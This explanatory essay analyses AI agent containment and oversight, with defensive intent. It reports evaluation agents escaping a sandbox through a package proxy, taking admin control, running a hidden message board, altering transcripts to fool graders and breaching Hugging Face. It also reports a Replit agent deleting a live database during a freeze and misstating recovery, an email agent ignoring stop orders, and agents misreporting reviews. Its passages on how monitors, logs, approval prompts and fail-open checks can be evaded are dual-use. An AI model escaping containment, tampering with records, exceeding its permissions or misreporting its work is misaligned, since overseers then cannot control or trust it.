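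That defence is stronger for May than for July. By late May, agents had already reached the internet through the service, and a team inside OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access and activity on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs. Agents used a new flaw in July, but they had already shown that the service could be a way out. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the tests with the service still connected to both the agents and the internet.

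Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some of its work did require packages or web pages. Both can be right, since an agent may need packages without needing a service that can fetch new ones from the internet while the agent is running.

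An operator could, for example, download the packages in advance, check them, and give each run its own writable copy. Agents would then be unable to reach the service that did the downloading. If each run needed 50 packages of 20 megabytes each, its copy would take up one gigabyte, and 10,000 simultaneous copies would need about 10 terabytes. A single read-only collection shared by all agents would need far less space, but its server would have to keep each agent from seeing what the others had requested.

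Either arrangement keeps most of the reliability benefit, because runs no longer depend on public sites. The main drawback is that an agent that needs a package nobody included has to do without it or wait for a person to add it. An operator who keeps a live connection to avoid this has to treat the package service as part of the security boundary and scrutinize it as closely as the hypervisor, since a flaw in either can let an agent escape. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment.

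## Monitoring, logs and alerts built for operations

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, so operators also monitor their systems. Most of this monitoring exists to keep services running. It tracks whether a service responds, how quickly, how many requests end in errors and how close the machines are to full capacity. When one of these measures crosses a threshold, the monitoring software alerts an on-call engineer, who tries to restore normal service.

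Operational monitoring relies on trouble making a service slower, busier or less reliable. Accidents usually do, but a competent intruder need not noticeably affect any of these measures, and one who wants to keep using the service has a good reason to keep it running well. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests on a typical day and alerts engineers when traffic rises 20% above normal. An intruder who sends 2,000 requests a day adds only 0.02%. If the intruder uses a stolen credential, the requests succeed, so the error rate doesn't rise either.

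Security monitoring checks who is doing what and whether they have a reason to. It watches for events such as new administrator accounts, connections to unfamiliar destinations and programs that gain unexpected permissions. Operational and security monitoring can give very different impressions of the same system. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI copied the part of its package service that agents had used as their main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders. Measured by load alone, this was a busy service. But only about 1.2 million of the files and folders belonged to the board, and from a sample of the rest, METR estimates that over 90% came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use.

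### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring produced three alerts about the agents in just over three weeks. The first came on 27 June, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool detected something on the research network checking which services other machines offered, often an early step in an attack. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI, they also linked it to agents' use of the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

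In this case the monitoring worked, but the decision that followed was the weak point. Responders can often close an operational alert once they find a known cause, because a burst of activity from a test usually ends when the test does. ExploitGym's tasks also require agents to attack software, so suspicious activity may have looked normal. If a hacking test sets off 100 such alerts and only one comes from an agent escaping its sandbox, a responder who dismisses them all will be right about 99 of them but miss the escape.

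The second alert followed the outage that agents caused late on 4 July by overloading the package service. Engineers who investigated the next day found signs that someone had administrator-level control: an unauthorised user account, altered settings and added programs that could run commands. By then, the agents had held administrator rights for almost nine days. The outage led to their discovery, and an intruder that didn't cause one might have kept control for much longer. METR found that the agents in the July runs only rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people.

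OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt service. The agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online and about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began.

Rebuilding returned the service, but not the agents, to a known state. OpenAI had trained their model while the old message board and the old route to the internet were available, so deleting the messages didn't remove what the model had learned from using them.

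OpenAI's staff also treated related events separately. One team had noticed the message board in late May, and the responders on 27 June had identified it, but OpenAI says that its existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Handling incidents separately works reasonably well when failures are independent, but when the same adversary causes several of them, the connection between them may be the most important thing to find.

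OpenAI's report lists no alert between 6 July and 18 July, the period in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference.

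The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity involving the package service's permissions. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 stored secrets and took control of the host machine. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

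OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI therefore connected the two incidents by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended.

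| OpenAI's step | Effect on an outage | Effect on an opponent that will try again |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the alert to an evaluation and let it run (27 June) | Avoids needless disruption | Gives the opponent more time |
| Preserve the old storage (5 July) | Helps explain the failure | Also keeps evidence of what the opponent did |
| Rebuild the service and block the known flaw (5–6 July) | Removes the fault | Closes one route |
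| Resume evaluations (7 July) | Returns to normal work | Lets the opponent look for another route |
| Block the evaluation and shut down the models (20–29 July) | Would be excessive | Removes the opponent |

Shutting down the research models took longer than repairing the service. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that model family, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

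### Debugging logs and evidence

Both investigations relied heavily on logs. A program usually writes its own debugging log, which helps programmers find faults. It may drop entries when it is busy or delete old ones to save space. Losing a few entries seldom matters, because a recurring fault will produce more. Programmers also have no reason to suspect that a faulty program is trying to mislead them.

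To serve as evidence, a record must withstand deliberate tampering. The person or agent it describes must not control the software that writes it. Any gaps or later changes must be detectable, and the timestamps must be reliable.

A hash chain is a common way to detect changes to a log. A hash is a short number computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Each entry's hash is computed from the previous hash and the new record, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), where rᵢ is the record and H is the hash function. Changing record 500 in a log of 1,000 therefore changes all 501 hashes from that point on. But H is public, so an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute them, just as anyone can recompute a plain checksum. An operator can catch this by copying the latest hash to a machine the intruder can't reach. If the operator does this every minute, the intruder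 can rewrite only about the last minute of the log without being caught.

The records METR worked with fell well short of this standard. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When METR tested this method on about 139,000 actions whose times it knew, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Resets of the agents' containers had also erased the record of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the message board.

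OpenAI copied the message board a day after agents had gained control of the machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. METR also had the agents' transcripts and could trace messages on the board to the agents that had written them. An agent would have had to remove a message from both the board and its own transcript to hide it completely.

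Who reads the logs matters too. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that METR would have detected them.

An agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than a log. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a "review passed" log entry written by the agent doesn't prove that the work passed review.

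### Two statements about altered transcripts

METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined (about 7%) did not fully match what the agent had done. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases it already knew about. The agents hoped to fool the scoring software, which they wrongly expected to check how they had obtained their answers. METR saw no agent succeed in changing an entry already in the transcript, but could not rule this out.

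OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, and neither report says exactly how METR's transcripts relate to those logs.

Both statements can be true if they describe different records. OpenAI may keep a log that the agents could not influence, separate from the transcripts it gave to METR. But METR guessed that a model scoring the agents' work would have read transcripts like those METR received, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

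OpenAI may instead mean that nobody changed the logs. This reading fits METR's failure to find any changes after the fact. It is less reassuring, though, because an intact log can accurately record a false answer and so mislead a monitor about what the agent did.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Those monitors might have noticed the tampering. METR reports that the agents had to prepare the alterations in steps that remained visible in the transcript, and that they often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

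*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's statement false. That conclusion assumes that OpenAI and METR are referring to the same logs, which the published reports don't establish. The essay's broader criticism, that neither report can prove its records are complete and unaltered, is stronger. It recommends that the software that runs an agent's commands sign each log entry with a key the agent doesn't hold, and that a container reset never delete past entries.

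Signatures on log entries would make later changes detectable, but an agent that deceives the signing software will still get a valid signature on a false entry. The signing software therefore has to observe what actually runs, from somewhere the agent can't interfere with it.

The agents themselves began signing some of their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, which made that signature useless.

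### When a check is down or late

Some safeguards monitor a system, while others must approve a request before it goes ahead. Microsoft's *Content filter* describes software that runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through several classification models to detect harmful content. If such a check breaks down or responds too slowly, the service must either fail open, letting the request through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing it.

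The argument for failing open is availability. Suppose a service works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every request must also pass an equally reliable check that fails independently, failing closed doubles the downtime to about 86 minutes. With five such checks, it reaches 4.3 hours. Nearly all the people affected would be ordinary users, and for some of them a refusal could do more harm than an unchecked answer.

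If a single check fails open and is down 0.1% of the time, about 0.1% of requests go through unchecked. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and harmful requests arrive at random, only about one in 10 million is both harmful and unchecked. But an adversary who can tell when the check is down can send harmful requests only then. Downtime of 0.1% is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, long enough to send about 2,600 harmful requests at 60 a minute.

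Product defaults can change as developers give more weight to this risk. Kubernetes lets operators attach an outside check that must approve changes to a group of machines. In the beta version of this feature, Kubernetes by default allowed a change if the check didn't answer within 30 seconds. In the stable version, introduced in 2019, it by default refuses the change if the check doesn't answer within 10 seconds. Operators can choose either behaviour, but many will probably keep the default.

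Failing closed also creates a security risk, because an adversary who can disable the check can shut down the whole service. Operators can limit this risk by blocking only the riskier actions while a check is down. For instance, an agent might still be allowed to read its own files but not to send email or change permissions.

A monitor that only observes the system fails open by default. If it breaks, the system keeps running, and the lack of alerts looks the same as a period without incidents. The monitor can send a regular signal while it is working, and the harness can pause the agents when the signal stops. OpenAI is also adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work.

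### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People who respond to alerts can fail open too. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary. It now expects on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

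Along with the rule, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents this way. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors may give less warning of other kinds of attack, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its detection of this behaviour.

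Under the rule, the 19 July alert would have required a pause by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But responders only linked the alert to ExploitGym later, and they could not pause an activity they had not identified. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop evaluations by task, agent or workload type.

The new rule's effect also depends on how OpenAI's staff define a false positive. When they handled the 27 June alert, responders had already established that the suspicious activity was real and knew which evaluation had caused it. A strict reading of the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation, because explaining an alert does not make it a false positive. But a responder who counted any activity expected in a hacking test as a false alarm could still have let the evaluation continue.

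Thirty minutes is also a long time for agents that work quickly. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first making one of its servers reveal its settings. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, so a pause could come an hour after the flag, which would have been too late to keep the credentials secret. But the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers about 11 hours after posting the credentials, so a pause could still have prevented most of the damage.

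Under the rule, each false alarm that staff can't dismiss in time interrupts legitimate research. Frequent interruptions could also pressure responders to dismiss alerts too quickly. Better signals help with both problems. OpenAI is adding decoys, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any use of one is a sign of trouble.

The rule still relies on somebody answering the alert, and for now the evaluation keeps running if nobody does. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people on call don't respond within a short time.

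## Human approval of an agent's actions

An alert reaches the people on call after the activity has begun, but with an approval step, the user decides before the agent's action is carried out. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the harness holds it back while showing the user a description. The harness then carries out the action if the user accepts, or reports the refusal to the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every command.

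Confirmation prompts are good at catching slips. Someone about to erase the wrong folder will often notice when the prompt shows the folder's name, because they know which one they meant. The consent prompt in Windows' User Account Control helps in the same way. A person approving an agent's action has less to compare it with, because the agent wrote the command and they may have only a general idea of how to do the task.

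An approval step can stop an adversary only if the user reads and understands the description of the action, and the description matches what the harness will do. The user must also have no easier way to continue, because a busy user will probably take one.

### What users see and how they avoid it

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports fall into both groups). Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script, and the prompt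 doesn't show the script's contents.

Most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. Some show only a request to allow "this action". Products offer fuller descriptions, such as a preview of every changed line, mainly for file edits, although commands can do more damage than most edits.

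Reading approval prompts also takes time. A developer who received 200 prompts a day and needed 15 seconds to read each one properly would spend 50 minutes reading them, and one click on "don't ask again" would avoid much of that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that software shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

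Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so the quality of the prompts made no difference in those sessions.

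### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Accepting the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

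Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier (a language model) behind Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including all but six of the ones testers had refused.

The testers also became less careful as they worked. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed the same. At one prompt a minute, a user would reach 50 in under an hour. The overall refusal rate of 13.6% therefore overstates the protection against an adversary that can choose when to act.

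In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But in the experiment, testers refused a clearly dangerous command only about four and a half times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general. If people were reading the prompts closely, the difference should be much larger.

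Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, since plans describe the work in ordinary language and call for an opinion. But people also reject plans because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step in one.

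Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. It chose the comparison, and the result favored its own classifier. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious problem. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like ordinary users. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted, which may have made them careless, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

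The study also deliberately kept dangerous commands rare, at one per session. This reasonably imitates normal work, but it tests people in the conditions where they are likely to do worst. The results don't show how well the same testers would have done with five carefully chosen prompts a day. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused during the experiment, which matters because a check that refused every command would have scored 100%.

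### Comparing manual approval with the classifier in use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

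Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. One of the engineers interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, switches from auto mode to checking each tool call by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many others do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the users who approve each step are more careful.

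Both percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 300 of 10,000 under auto mode. The stated rates would then give about six harmful sessions under manual approval and about seven under auto mode. The comparison depends on how often the systems flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic did not publish. The production figures are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, though they point in the same direction.

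Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks that got past the classifier to improve it, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weak points, so the rate in ordinary use should be different.

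Mistakes by a well-meaning agent can be harder to judge than attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version of the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In those cases, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a shared project) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

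That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of them, and a slower second check reconsidered only what the first had flagged. The second check removed most of the false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions than the first check alone, which missed 6.6% of the 52 cases by Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That recommendation is consistent with its experiment, which found that people review a long stream of prompts badly but did not test how well they review a few important ones.

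### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people search many harmless images for a few dangerous ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss targets much more often when the targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in a simulated baggage search quadrupled when the share of images with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

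*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People still seem able to recognise a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target rose sharply. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true rise may be somewhat smaller than the average.

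An invented example shows how much this second quantity matters. Suppose a user judges how suspicious each command looks and refuses any that score above a threshold. Safe commands score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Safe commands refused | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

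The user is equally good at telling safe commands from dangerous ones in all three rows. Out of 10,000 commands, one of them dangerous, the user refuses almost 1,600 safe commands at a threshold of 1 and about 13 at a threshold of 3. A user who wants to get any work done will gradually move towards the higher threshold. This may be sensible if the danger is an accident that would take an hour to repair. But it also helps an adversary, because the user applies a threshold learned from ordinary commands to the adversary's commands.

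Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each decision makes the effect stronger, probably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Approval prompts may provide similar feedback, since a user who accepts a command usually sees that nothing went wrong. Training doesn't solve the problem, as Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers.

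Inattention also contributes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for either rare or common targets and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. The numbers from this research don't carry over directly to commands, because reading a command requires more knowledge than spotting a shape. But the research would lead us to expect a decline like the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

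Few remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and telling people whether they had found them, but this also produced more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed test cases into the work instead. They added 50 images with known targets to 250 real ones, a tenth of which contained a target, and told participants after each test image where the target was. Participants then found more of the real targets. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and check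 their performance.

A harness could do the same by occasionally showing a fake dangerous command and telling users who approve it that it was a test. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. Fake deletion commands might help users notice real deletions but not permission changes. Fake commands are therefore more useful against common mistakes than against an adversary who chooses an unfamiliar action.

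### Approvals and freezes that were only instructions

Some operators rely on instructions that tell the agent to ask for approval before acting. This often works, since models usually follow instructions, but if the agent acts without asking or waiting for an answer, even an attentive user can't prevent the action.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nobody should change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty results and had violated an instruction not to proceed without approval. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. The agent's explanation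 is weak evidence of why it acted, since it was wrong about the recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating the databases that developers use for testing from those that serve customers, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. The separation is the most important change for containing the agent, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores a freeze.

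In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab (Fortune, 2026), lost control of an agent that was going through her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted by Willison), but it began deleting messages in bulk. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued until she ran to the computer.

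Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. The shortened version left out her instruction, which was the only thing that made the agent wait. Compaction is a reliability mechanism because it lets an agent continue a task that would otherwise have to end. If the harness had required confirmation for every deletion, the model could have lost the instruction without deleting any mail.

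The third case concerns permissions, and accounts of it conflict. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, had decided in December 2025 to delete and recreate a system used by customers, causing a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Amazon's cloud division treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions as those people. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, although changes of this kind normally require it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool.

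Amazon replied that "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, caused the December event, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the report of a second event entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

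Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much blame the AI deserves, but both describe an agent with overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the outage without AI, but an agent makes such a role more dangerous if it acts faster than the engineer or tries things the engineer wouldn't. Kiro's prompt goes to the person already using the role, so it doesn't provide a second opinion. Amazon has since added that check by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

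### Approvals that do more

An approval requirement gives more protection when something other than the model enforces it. The harness or the target system should refuse the action until it receives a valid approval, and the agent must not be able to create that approval or change the approval rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit files in a user's project folders without approval. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could give itself more permissions by changing its own settings. In the platform's most restrictive mode, the agent can only propose changes, and the user has to make them.

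The approval also has to cover the exact action that follows. If a user approves a command that runs a script, and the agent edits the script before it runs, the harness will carry out something the user never saw. A harness can prevent this by storing, with the approval, a hash of the command and every file it depends on. Just before running the command, it recomputes the hash and rejects the approval if the hash has changed. Each approval should also work only once, so that permission to delete one folder doesn't become permission to delete others.

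Even an approval for one exact action needs a description that people can understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could undo the action. For a deletion, the prompt could show the number of files and whether a backup exists. The harness has to obtain these facts itself, because a description written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake or hide what the agent is doing.

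A refusal has to cover other routes to the same result. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions, and agents normally look for an alternative after a refusal. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. An approval prompt attached only to the internal drive would not have caught this attempt.

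People have more time to read approval requests when there are fewer of them, so some software teams automate the routine decisions. Vorwerck recounts that before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that had a small model approve about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. The engineer still reviews anything Claude writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

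Filtering also makes dangerous actions a larger share of the prompts a person reviews, which should help with the problem of rare targets. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. A person who reviews all of them will find danger in 0.1%. If a classifier instead flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones, rates that Anthropic measured in separate tests, and the person reviews only the flagged actions, they will see about 49 prompts, of which nine, or 18%, are dangerous. But nobody will review the dangerous action that the classifier missed.

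Some experienced users supervise agents without approving each step. They turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Interrupting may work better than frequent approval prompts for slow mistakes, such as an agent pursuing the wrong design for half an hour, but it doesn't help with an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

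### A second person

Two-person authorisation requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. Banks have long used it for large payments, and Anthropic uses it for access to its model weights. It protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, since neither can authorise the action alone. It can also catch mistakes, but that depends on how carefully the two people check the action.

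If each of two people independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, at least one would refuse about 25% of them. If each refused 80%, at least one would refuse 96%. A second person therefore adds little when both people approve prompts out of habit. Even these figures may be too high, because someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a request may read it less carefully.

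Becker and colleagues note that in visual search, one study found that a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, while another found that it did not. They add that a second searcher may cost too much in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read the images. Software teams can reduce the cost by asking for a second person only for actions that would be hard to reverse.

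The second reviewer needs an independent view of the action. If both reviewers read the same summary from the agent, one misleading sentence can mislead them both. Anthropic faced this problem with its classifier, so it showed the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tested a version that included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions.

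A human reviewer usually needs more context than the command and the original request. But the reviewer can first look at the command and its likely effects, decide whether the request justifies them, and only then read the agent's reasons. The harness should also check each reviewer's identity itself, since agents have sometimes falsely claimed that someone approved their work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

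Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. The Act does not require a person to approve every action. Its high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as employment, education and policing, and AI in some regulated products. Many coding and email agents will probably fall outside it.

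The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 also requires that systems enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (current text in European Commission, *Article 14*). Awareness alone may not achieve much. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers accepted a dangerous command even though they knew that somebody was evaluating their work.

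The requirement is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, so the second person cannot merely countersign the first one's decision. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

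None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Developers have until those dates to decide how a stop button should work. Yue's messages to OpenClaw went to the model, which kept deleting her email. A reliable stop button has to act on the harness, so that it can end the agent's actions whatever the model outputs.

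## Layers and redundancy

Every safeguard lets some things through, so operators usually combine several. The argument comes from reliability engineering. If one check misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second independently misses 10% of what gets past the first, both miss only 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one layer.

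Most real systems fall somewhere between checks that miss independently and checks that always miss together. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For two checks that each miss 10% of cases, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

A shared cause can produce such a correlation. Suppose an outage or a stolen administrator password disables both checks 1% of the time, and they otherwise miss independently, with each missing 10% overall. Both then miss 1.8% of the time. Ten such layers would all miss almost exactly 1% of the time, a hundred million times the one in 10 billion expected if they were independent, and adding an eleventh would make no noticeable difference.

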